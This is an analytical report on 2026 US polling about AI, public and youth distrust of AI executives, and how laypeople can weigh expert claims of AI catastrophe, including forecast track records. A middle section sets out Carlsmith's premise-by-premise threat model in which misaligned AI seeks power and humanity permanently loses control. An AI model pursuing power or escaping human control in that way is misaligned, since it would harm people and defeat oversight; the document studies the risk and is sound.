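The most reliable figures for autumn 2026 come from the AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that the centre interviewed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September, starting the day after Altman and Amodei spoke at the Security Council. The centre draws its panel at random from the population, and the margin of error was 2.9 percentage points. Of those interviewed, 64% said AI technology in the United States was developing too quickly, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow.

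Democrats were more worried than Republicans (76% to 54%), but a majority of both wanted slower development. The centre also asked how important various aims should be in the government's approach to AI. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten called it extremely or very important to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many wanted the government to protect workers. About half gave the same importance to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China, the main reason Trump gave for not slowing down.

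Other pollsters found similar worries that month. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published six days after Amodei's essay, reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, and that most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. "Harm people" covers everything from a faulty medical chatbot to extinction, so it is unclear how many had extinction in mind. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious in an *Economist*/YouGov poll from 18 to 21 September.

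Americans had been growing more critical of AI well before the September appeals. Quinnipiac University (2026) repeated several questions from April 2025 in a poll released on 30 March. Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) covered the poll and connected people's worries with the huge sums companies were spending on the technology. In its regular survey with Bentley University, Gallup (2026) found that Americans had become less enthusiastic about AI, and Semafor reported the figures. Pew has asked since 2021 whether people feel more concerned or more excited about AI in daily life, and The News International's *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (2026) compared Pew's first result with its latest.

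| Pollster | Opinion | Earlier | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University | AI will do more harm than good in my day-to-day life | 44% (2025) | 55% |
| Quinnipiac University | AI will do more harm than good in education | 54% (2025) | 64% |
| Quinnipiac University | The government is not doing enough to regulate AI | 69% (2025) | 74% |
| Gallup | AI does more harm than good | 31% (2025) | nearly 40% |
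| Pew | I am more concerned than excited about AI | 37% (2021) | more than 50% |

Attitudes to AI among Gallup's respondents improved for two years after the open letters of 2023, then worsened in 2026. If the warnings of 2023 alarmed the public, the alarm did not last, or something else outweighed it. Many people tried ChatGPT for themselves in those years, and finding it useful may have reassured them more than the warnings frightened them.

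### Trust in the people who speak

Pew's question about technology leaders covers everyone from chip makers to the owners of social networks. In August 2026, CNBC and the polling company Generation Lab published a survey that named individuals. They questioned 1,088 Americans aged 18 to 34, according to IT之家's *调查发现美国年轻人普遍不信任AI，以及主张“拥抱AI”的科技巨头* (2026). Wilkins (2026), in *Young People Hate AI CEOs*, gives the question as "who do you trust to act responsibly on AI?" and lists most of the results.

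Most respondents distrusted each of the nine executives on the list. Distrust was highest for Alex Karp, the head of the data company Palantir, at 81%, and was 79% for Peter Thiel. More than three in four did not trust Amodei. Distrust was 71% for Zuckerberg, 70% for Musk and 69% for Altman. Satya Nadella of Microsoft did best, though only 35% trusted him.

These young adults trusted executives who warn about AI no more than those who reassure. Amodei has published more about AI's dangers than anyone else on the list, yet he scored lower on trust than Zuckerberg, who rejects a joint slowdown. If executives issue warnings to win the public's trust, it is not working with this age group.

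Amodei's result may be partly due to his obscurity, since people who have never heard of him have no reason to trust him and may choose "don't trust" for that reason alone. Suppose that half of the respondents did not know who he was and that all of them chose "don't trust". If 76% of all respondents chose it, then only 52% of those who knew him distrusted him. Obscurity can't fully explain such results, though, because Zuckerberg and Musk are among the most famous people in the country.

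Public opinion of famous people also reflects matters other than AI. *How Americans view Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg* (Sakla, 2025) reports a Pew survey from February 2025 in which 54% of Americans had an unfavourable view of Musk and two-thirds had an unfavourable view of Zuckerberg. Musk was then cutting government agencies on Trump's behalf, and Zuckerberg's social networks had been controversial for years. A person might distrust either man on AI without having heard anything he said about it.

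### Why people agree with speakers they distrust

People can want AI development to slow down without believing the technology leaders who call for it. About two-thirds of Americans had little or no confidence in those leaders, and 64% thought AI was developing too quickly. If Pew's November results also describe the people AP-NORC interviewed in September, at least three in ten Americans held both opinions. The true figure is probably higher, because each opinion is a reason to hold the other.

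Amodei told the public that his industry did not fully understand or control what it was building. Believing him would be a reason to want slower development, and so would thinking him reckless or greedy. Distrust would make people oppose a slowdown only if they thought the warnings were a trick to sell AI or keep out competitors, as some critics do.

Distrust matters much more to the question of who should be in charge of AI. In an October 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), nearly three-quarters of American adults supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers prove it safe. Many people must have supported both, which suggests a general wish for caution more than a preference for one plan. When asked who should decide how such AI develops, respondents most often chose international scientific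 organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations, ahead of the companies that build it. The institute campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, so its questions may have encouraged cautious answers.

The public has little faith in the available regulators either. In AP-NORC's poll, 31% approved of how Trump was handling AI. Asked which party would do a better job, 23% chose the Democrats and 21% the Republicans, while 39% said neither could be trusted. These answers offer little support for Sacks's proposal to let the labs set the pace, but they do not show confidence in a government licence.

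People can also want a slowdown for reasons that have nothing to do with superintelligence. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that his main concern was losing jobs, including his own, to self-driving trucks. His fear is a common one:

- When CBS News (2026) and YouGov interviewed 2,064 adults from 13 to 15 May, most people, young and old, expected AI to reduce the number of jobs.
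- In Gallup's survey, nearly eight in ten expected fewer jobs over the next decade and only 6% expected more.
- Draeger (2026), in *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, reported that 45% of Americans expected AI to have a negative effect on the economy, against 17% who expected a positive one.

Among the young adults in the Generation Lab survey, 45% thought AI would hurt their careers and 60% wanted companies to build data centres more slowly. Young adults are also behind a rise in concern about AI's effects on education and the environment, according to *Americans’ Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Park, 2026). Any of these people could tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast, much as some people signed the pause letter without accepting its argument.

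An executive who cites such polls as support should therefore be careful about saying what the public wants. Theusch and Amodei agree about the pace of AI but want different things from a slowdown. Slowing the training of new models for a year would give safety researchers time, but it would do little for Theusch if trucking companies could go on installing existing models. Laws to protect drivers' jobs would not satisfy Amodei.

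The polls are also poor evidence about whether AI is dangerous. In July 2026, researchers at Rutgers University and elsewhere asked 5,154 adults to judge whether 12 statements about AI were accurate. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) gives the average score as 48%, about what people would get by guessing. Daily users were far more likely to say that they understood the basics, but they scored only 49%. The fact that a majority fear models will act on their own does not establish whether models will do so, though people don't need to understand neural networks to have a legitimate say in how fast AI should change their lives.

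### Whether the speeches changed anyone's mind

The polls of late September cannot show whether Amodei and Altman persuaded the country without a comparable poll from before their appeals for a slowdown. The obvious candidate is an Economist/YouGov poll from May, in which 71% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). AP-NORC put the figure at 64% in September. Taken at face value, the two polls would mean that the appeals reduced support for a slowdown by seven percentage points, which is implausible.

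The drop is more likely to come from differences in the pollsters' methods. YouGov recruits volunteers to an online panel, while AP-NORC selects people at random. Small changes in question wording or order can also move an answer by several points. Sampling error adds further variation. Two polls of AP-NORC's size, each with a margin of error of 2.9 points, would have to differ by about four points for the difference to be statistically significant.

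Asking the same question in the same way would remove these problems but not the hardest one, that so much else happened at the same time. The appeals came soon after the summer's break-ins and in the same weeks as Trump's attacks on the idea of slowing down. Data centres were also an issue in major races before the November elections. A voter who grew more worried that month might have read Amodei's essay, heard about the Hugging Face break-in or watched a neighbour lose a job, and the answer "too quickly" would not show which.

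The executives' warnings were also partly a response to those events, as Amodei's essay was to the Hugging Face incident. If a break-in worries both the public and the head of Anthropic, his statements and the public's answers will be correlated even if nobody listens to him.

Claims about Trump's influence need the same caution. In the Rutgers survey, which ended on 1 August, 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted strict regulation of AI, a gap of five points. In AP-NORC's September poll, the gap on whether AI was developing too quickly was 22 points. Republicans may have followed Trump when he attacked the idea of slowing down, but the wider gap doesn't establish this, because the first question was about rules and the second was about speed. A Republican could have wanted both strict rules for AI and fast development in America all along.

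Random assignment can separate the effect of a message from the effects of the events around it, as Hoes and Gilardi did in their experiments with headlines. Their results make it plausible that a widely reported warning slightly raises people's estimate of the danger. But researchers could not randomly assign who heard about the Security Council meeting. The nearest substitute would be to interview the same people shortly before and after a speech, and to ask which news they had seen in between.

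Few pollsters collect anything close to that. Our World in Data says long-run, comparable data on opinions about AI are rare because most surveys capture a single moment. It recommends two YouGov series, one on whether workers worry that machines will take their jobs and one on whether robots will ever surpass human intelligence. YouGov updates both twice a year, which is often enough to follow a trend. But Amodei's essay and the Security Council meeting were eleven days apart, so both would fall between the same two readings.

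## How well the claims are argued

Dario Amodei has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe from AI at 10% to 25%, while Marc Andreessen dismisses the idea that AI will decide to kill everyone. Few people can check either claim for themselves. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a layperson can reasonably trust one expert more than another, and suggested five kinds of evidence:

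1. the experts' arguments, including how they answer each other
2. agreement from other experts
3. appraisals by people able to judge them, such as degrees and prizes
4. the experts' interests and biases
5. their record on earlier questions

A speaker's interests are often the easiest evidence to find. Goldman cites research in which 38% of non-profit-sponsored studies of new cancer drugs reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. But AI executives have interests on both sides, as Sam Altman's two Senate hearings showed, so a listener needs the other evidence too. The main criticism of the entrepreneurs is that their arguments are too weak for the influence they have.

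### Who counts as an expert

Ballantyne (2019) uses the term "epistemic trespassers" for people who are competent in one field but pass judgement in another where they are not, a common fault among successful people. His best-known example is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and peace and then promoted huge doses of vitamin C as a treatment for cancer. Ballantyne holds that an expert needs enough of a field's evidence and enough skill to interpret it. Elon Musk's success with cars and rockets had given him neither the evidence nor the skill to judge AI when he began warning about it in 2014.

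It is hard to say who counts as an expert on humanity's future. Ballantyne calls a question "hybridized" when answering it takes evidence or skills from several fields. Explaining what killed the dinosaurs, for example, takes geology, palaeontology, climatology and oceanography. Whether AI will end humanity is at least as hybridized, since it depends on biology and politics as well as computer science. By this standard, Geoffrey Hinton trespasses outside his field when he estimates the chance of extinction, as does a sociologist who dismisses the risk.

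Trespassers, who judge questions outside their own field, can defend themselves by arguing that the other field has nothing relevant to offer, that their own evidence settles the matter, or that their skills transfer. Ballantyne thinks these defences rarely succeed. Andreessen relies on the second when he argues that AI cannot turn on people because it is mathematics and code. Admirers of famous founders tend to rely on the third, but transfer has limits. Ballantyne describes an experiment in which schoolboys fired BB guns at an underwater target. Those who had learned how water bends light adjusted faster when the experimenters changed the depth, because the same principle still applied. It is unclear what principle would carry over from running a company to forecasting extinction.

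Ballantyne allows people to investigate questions outside their field and make conditional claims about them. Amodei doesn't need to be a virologist to say that if a model gives accurate instructions for making a pathogen, more people will be able to make one. Estimating a single probability of catastrophe is different because it requires answers from every field involved.

Noahpinion's *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* objects that somebody has to decide where a field's boundaries lie. Researchers in an established discipline could claim a question they have hardly studied and tell everyone else to keep out. No discipline has a strong claim to questions about humanity's future, so the charge of trespassing gives founders a reason to be less confident but not to keep quiet.

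### The arithmetic of a long argument

When a conclusion requires several premises to be true together, its probability is the product of theirs, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. Five premises at 90% each give the conclusion a probability of 59%, and five at 70% each give it only 17%. A speaker's story about the future can therefore be unlikely even when each step in it is likely.

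In a 2023 interview, Amodei put the chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10% to 25% (quoted in Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*). He did not give separate figures for misuse and for failures of the model, or explain how he combined them. The estimate is an informed person's hunch, and it would be unfair to treat it as a measurement because he did not present it as one.

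Other people's risk estimates are no firmer. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from below 0.01%, by Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, with Musk at 10% to 30%. Some of these people mean extinction, while others mean a permanent loss of power. The same list gives Hinton's estimate as 10% to 20%, but *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) gives it as 50%. Hinton has explained that his own view is above 50% and that he lowers it because colleagues he respects are less worried. The lower figure therefore already includes other people's opinions, so counting it alongside their estimates counts some opinions twice.

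Researchers have published much fuller arguments than the entrepreneurs have. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith wrote one of the most careful, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, for Open Philanthropy in 2021. He divided the argument that power-seeking AI is dangerous into six premises, gave his reasons for each at length, and estimated how likely each was if the previous ones were true.

| Premise | Probability | Running product |
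|---|---|---|
| By 2070, people will be able to build AI that plans strategically and has advanced abilities, at an affordable price | 65% | 65% |
| They will have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Aligned systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some misaligned systems will seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
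| Nearly all of humanity will permanently lose power as a result | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss will be an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Opponents of an argument in this form can say exactly which premise they dispute. Andreessen's comparison of AI to a toaster is an objection to the fourth premise. Mark Zuckerberg's argument that customers will reject disobedient agents is an objection to the third, since it implies that misaligned systems will not look attractive for long.

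The total is still very uncertain. Raising each of the first five probabilities by ten percentage points would give 12%, and lowering each by ten points would give just under 2%. Carlsmith raised his total to more than 10% in 2022. The reviewers Open Philanthropy asked to assess the report gave totals ranging from far below 1% to more than 70%, though setting out the steps had shown them where they disagreed.

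Multiplying premises can also understate a danger that could come about in several ways. Carlsmith considered only AI that seeks power, whereas Amodei also counted misuse. Suppose there were three other independent routes to catastrophe, each as likely as Carlsmith's original total of 5%. The chance of at least one of the four happening would be 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%, which is within Amodei's range. The three added figures are invented, so this doesn't confirm Amodei's estimate, but someone could accept Carlsmith's original total and still reach a similar figure.

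The entrepreneurs have sometimes stated parts of this reasoning. In a 2015 blog post, Altman wrote that a superhuman machine probably wouldn't care about people either way, but might wipe them out while pursuing some other goal, because most goals "could make use of resources currently being used by humans". Musk recommended Bostrom's book, and in 2026 Amodei set out the argument about power-seeking before disputing part of it. None of the three has published a breakdown like Carlsmith's. The criticism is therefore largely right about the founders' own statements, but refuting Musk's comparison of AI to a demon does not refute Carlsmith's argument. Carlsmith is also no longer a disinterested outsider, since he joined Anthropic in 2025.

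### False precision and assumed inevitability

AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates the effects of automated systems, thinks the fuller arguments have faults too. Its position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), argues that people who forecast AGI or catastrophe are putting numbers on their ignorance. Anyone can check a coin's probability of landing heads by tossing it many times, but nobody can repeat the invention of superintelligence. Polling experts about it collects personal judgements, and a formula doesn't turn those into data.

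Critics are right that these numbers are judgements, but governments still have to act on such judgements. A minister who declines to regulate AI because the danger is speculative has also judged that it is small. Katja Grace, who leads a large survey of AI researchers, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that every policy implicitly relies on a guess about the future, so hearing well-informed people's guesses is better than leaving the guess unstated. She also warns against treating the survey's forecasts as highly reliable.

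Loi and colleagues also compare probabilities. They describe a path from human rights violations to the erosion of democracy, then to a failure of countries to cooperate, and finally to an inability to deal with threats to humanity's existence. They consider this path about as plausible as a catastrophe from misaligned AI. They may be right, and they concede that their suspicion of a bias against such complicated paths needs more research. But each added step makes the path less likely, as with Carlsmith's, and they give no figures, so a reader can't tell whether the two paths are comparably likely.

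Their second complaint is that leading AI figures treat AGI as inevitable. Policy must then adapt to a forecast as if it were a fact, and citizens no longer get to ask whether they want such systems at all. Loi and colleagues quote Altman's January 2025 statement that "we are now confident we know how to build AGI", and take him to have claimed that it could arrive that year, though the quoted sentence contains no date. Their complaint does apply to Altman's essays, as Barkett's similar one did, but it describes the most alarmed people poorly. The signatories who asked for a ban on superintelligence in 2025 must have thought that governments could prevent it, and Scher and colleagues, who work for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, have drafted an agreement under which the United States and China would do so.

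Loi and colleagues also think the focus on extinction only appears neutral. Nearly everyone wants humanity to survive, so a plan to prevent extinction seems to need no political debate. But the calculation behind it leaves out dignity and justice because they are hard to count. This is a serious objection to longtermists who multiply small probabilities by trillions of future lives. It is weaker against Amodei's estimate, because a 10% chance of killing everyone now alive is 800 million expected deaths, and someone who cares only about present people and their rights would have strong reason to prevent that.

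In *Making AI Inevitable*, the Georgetown University political scientists Fisher and Severini (2025) examine the assumption of inevitability historically. They argue that people disagree about AI's future mainly because they hold different beliefs about history, and only partly because they disagree about the technology. They write that those who expect AGI to transform society soon have to defend three claims: that a machine can be intelligent and people can recognise when it is, that trends from the distant past are a guide to the future, and that technological progress will keep accelerating.

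Fisher and Severini trace the third claim to long before Silicon Valley. In 1909 the American historian Henry Adams, extrapolating partly from the growth of coal output, predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Ray Kurzweil later built a similar law from the history of computer chips and extended it back to the Big Bang. Fisher and Severini count Altman among his successors because he wrote in 2021 of a "Moore's Law for everything". Moore's Law is the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years. Fisher and Severini counter such laws by citing economists who found that research productivity halves roughly every 13 years, as new ideas become harder to find.

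Fisher and Severini's simple model compares how fast innovations appear with how fast new bottlenecks do. Progress accelerates if innovations grow faster and stagnates if bottlenecks do. Nobody can settle in advance which will happen, so they want historians and philosophers to join the computer scientists who advise governments. This is sound advice for a question that spans several fields. They also warn that belief in the inevitability of AGI can be self-fulfilling, because companies and countries that hold it will race to build AGI first.

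However, they make the burden of proof for a near-term warning look heavier than it is. An engineer who fears that next year's models will break into power stations needs only evidence about this year's models and a modest assumption about progress over twelve months, not a law of history. People who are sure that nothing drastic will happen also have a burden of proof, since they need to show that bottlenecks will hold back progress.

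### What AI researchers believe

Agreement among experts is Goldman's second kind of evidence, and it is easy to overcount. Suppose one expert's warning doubles the odds that a danger is real, raising a listener's estimate from 20% to 33%. If an equally reliable second expert reaches the same view independently, the odds double again and the estimate rises to 50%. But if the second expert repeats whatever the first one says, the estimate stays at 33%, however eminent the second expert is. Many people who worry about AI have read the same books and work at institutes with the same donors. Goldman does not require complete independence, though, only that the second expert would sometimes have noticed if the first one was wrong.

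More than half of the AI researchers in a survey reported in November 2026 favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). This suggests that support for a slowdown extends well beyond a few executives and campaigners. But researchers, like the public, may want a slowdown for reasons other than the risk of extinction.

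Several researchers at frontier labs had spoken about extinction that September. One at Anthropic put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" at more than 10% (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, 2026). Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at at least 10%, which he called "ridiculously high" (The Jerusalem Post, *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*). Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon (Chivers, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, 2026). All three know the technology well, but people who volunteer a warning are not a representative sample of their profession.

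For the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, researchers regularly collect forecasts from the same group of AI experts and from "superforecasters", people with excellent results in forecasting tournaments. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the round of May and June 2026. The median expert put the chance that by 2100 AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period at 2% if AI progressed slowly, and at 10% if it matched or surpassed the best people at both mental and physical tasks by 2030. Amodei expects very fast progress, so his disagreement with the typical expert may be more about speed than about how dangerous a given system would be.

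The superforecasters have something close to Goldman's third kind of evidence, a credential in forecasting. Unlike Nobel laureates, who are recognized for a discovery, they qualified by making accurate predictions. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 was 70%, compared with 62% among AI experts and 35% among the public. This is evidence that the public underestimates the risk of serious accidents, though an accident of that size is far from extinction.

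Survey results can depend more on who responds than on what the respondents know. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a poll of people who came to a talk at Harvard University. Before the talk, their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly severe was about 50%. AI researchers answering nearly the same question in 2023 gave a median of 5%. People who are already worried about AI are more likely to attend a talk about it.

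Critics of the extinction warnings can point to a survey by University College London, whose researchers asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what worried them most about AI. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, reports that only about 3% named existential risk, while about 11% named malicious use, 10% misuse, 9% misinformation, and 4% alignment and control. The result corrects the impression that most AI researchers worry most about extinction. But it doesn't show that they think the risk is negligible, because someone who puts it at 5% may still worry more about fraud, which is already happening.

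The 5% median comes from the October 2023 survey that Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues describe in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They received answers from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. The mean on that question was much higher, at 16.2%, because a minority gave very high figures. Amodei's range therefore includes the mean, but its lower end is twice the median. According to *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025), between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction.

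About 15% of the people Grace contacted took part, compared with 4% in the London survey. She tried to keep worried people from dominating by leaving risk out of the invitation and paying respondents. She also checked the answers of those who had thought little or not at all about the effects of machines smarter than people, and their median was also 5%. This is good evidence that activists didn't inflate the result. It also means many of the answers were first guesses, though these were typically the same as the considered answers.

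Older surveys deserve less weight. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) found that experts saw about a one in three chance that machine intelligence would turn out bad or extremely bad for humanity. Fisher and Severini point out that fewer than a third of the people contacted for the survey responded, and that about 68% of respondents came from conferences its organisers had run.

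### The record of dated predictions

Goldman thinks past performance may be a layperson's best evidence of whom to trust. Only an expert can say today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day can check by looking up. If the same person is repeatedly right about eclipses, people who know no astronomy have good reason to trust that person's next forecast. The entrepreneurs have made enough dated predictions about AI for readers to check them in a similar way, and the table lists ten well-known ones.

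| Speaker and date | Prediction | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Musk, November 2014 | "Something seriously dangerous" within five years, "10 years at most" | Wrong: nothing on the scale he feared by 2024 |
| Musk, April 2019 | "Next year for sure, we will have over a million robotaxis on the road" | Wrong: Tesla started a small service in 2025 |
| Huang, March 2024 | AI will "do well on every single one" of the tests people can devise, in five years | Open until March 2029 |
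| Musk, March 2024 | AI "will probably be smarter than any single human next year" | Wrong for 2025 |
| Amodei, October 2024 | Powerful AI "could come as early as 2026" but may take much longer | Too hedged to score; no system yet fits his whole definition |
| Altman, January 2025 | In 2025 "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" | Mostly right in programming, but hedged |
| Zuckerberg, January 2025 | Probably in 2025, AI that can be "a sort of midlevel engineer" | Right by 2026, debatable for 2025 |
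| Amodei, March 2025 | In three to six months, "AI is writing 90 percent of the code" | Wrong for the industry on that date; right at Anthropic by September 2026 |
| Amodei, May 2025 | Half of entry-level white-collar jobs could go in one to five years, with 10% to 20% unemployment | Open until May 2030; no sign of it in US unemployment |
| Altman, June 2025 | "2026 will likely see the arrival of systems that can figure out novel insights" | Right |

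(Axios paraphrased Amodei's forecast about jobs. The quotation marks elsewhere enclose the speakers' own words.)

Altman's forecast of new discoveries has done best. In May 2026, The Decoder reported, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about distances between points that Paul Erdős had posed in 1946. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's AI, Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859.

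Amodei was right about the direction of programming but too early about the date. Anthropic disclosed in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude had written more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September, about a year after his deadline. Other companies probably lag behind, because Anthropic has unlimited access to its own models and strong reasons to use them. Mass unemployment has not arrived. HRD America reported that the US unemployment rate was 4.0% in November 2026. Amodei's unemployment forecast has more than three years left, but the rate would have to rise very sharply to reach 10%.

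Musk was wrong on all three of his forecasts, and he has postponed his Mars landings many times. His forecast for 2025 was far off. In October 2025, Mazeika and colleagues gave AI agents real freelance projects in their *Remote Labor Index*, and the best agent did only 2.5% of them as well as a professional. Thirteen months later Anthropic reported 41.3% for its newest model, so anyone who had dismissed Musk's forecast entirely would also have been badly prepared.

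The wording of a forecast affects how far it can fail. The Brier score, a standard measure, penalises a forecaster according to the gap between the stated probability and what happened:

penalty = (probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not

If "for sure" means 99%, Musk's penalty for the robotaxi prediction is 0.98, close to the maximum of 1. It would have been 0.49 if he had said "probably" (taken as 70%) and 0.09 if he had said "may" (taken as 30%). Altman and Amodei use "may" and "could" far more than Musk does. This is often honest, but without a number nobody can tell a careful forecaster from one whose predictions are just hard to prove wrong.

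Ten famous statements are also a biased sample, because journalists remember striking forecasts and forget dull ones. Still, the forecasts about what AI could do on a computer came true sooner than those about roads and labour markets, where machines, laws and habits take longer to change. Andreessen's essay and manifesto make almost no predictions with a deadline, so he isn't in the table and readers have no forecasting record to judge him by.

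Being right about AI's progress in mathematics or code shows that a speaker understands how fast AI is improving, but not that they can judge whether it will kill everyone. People can't check that forecast as they can the eclipse in Goldman's example, because nobody would be left to check it if it came true, and survival would be consistent with a 10% chance of extinction. Forecasts of smaller disasters, such as Amodei's about a botnet, are more useful for testing a speaker's judgment of the danger.

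### The critics' record

Several sceptics have made predictions that did worse than Altman's. Theodore Modis, a forecaster who has long disputed Kurzweil's exponential curves, argued in 2005 that internet use would follow an S-curve, rising quickly and then levelling off. He gave a notional ceiling of about 72% of people. Fisher and Severini report that the share is now around 92% in the United States and still rising. An S-curve was a reasonable choice, since no more than 100% of people can use the internet, but Modis put the ceiling much too low. People who say that AI is about to level off have the same difficulty knowing where it will do so.

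The Nobel-winning economist Daron Acemoglu wrote in 2024 that without good information on the desired outcome, AI has to learn from people and so "will not lead to better than human performance". The mathematical results of 2026 count against any broad version of this claim, because no person had proved the Riemann hypothesis. He can fairly reply that he was writing about tasks without a clear test of success, whereas a proof is either right or wrong. His better-known forecast, that AI would raise American productivity by less than 1% in total over ten years, runs until 2034.

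In January 2022, LeCun gave an example of something he thought a machine could not learn from text alone: when someone pushes a table, an object on it moves too. He said that not even a "GPT-5000" would learn this. ChatGPT could answer such questions within about a year. Gary Marcus did better with a shorter-term forecast. In early 2024, he predicted that the year would bring either no GPT-5 or a disappointing one, and no robust fix for models making things up. OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025, and its models still made up facts then. But in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, Marcus had also published an article titled *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*.
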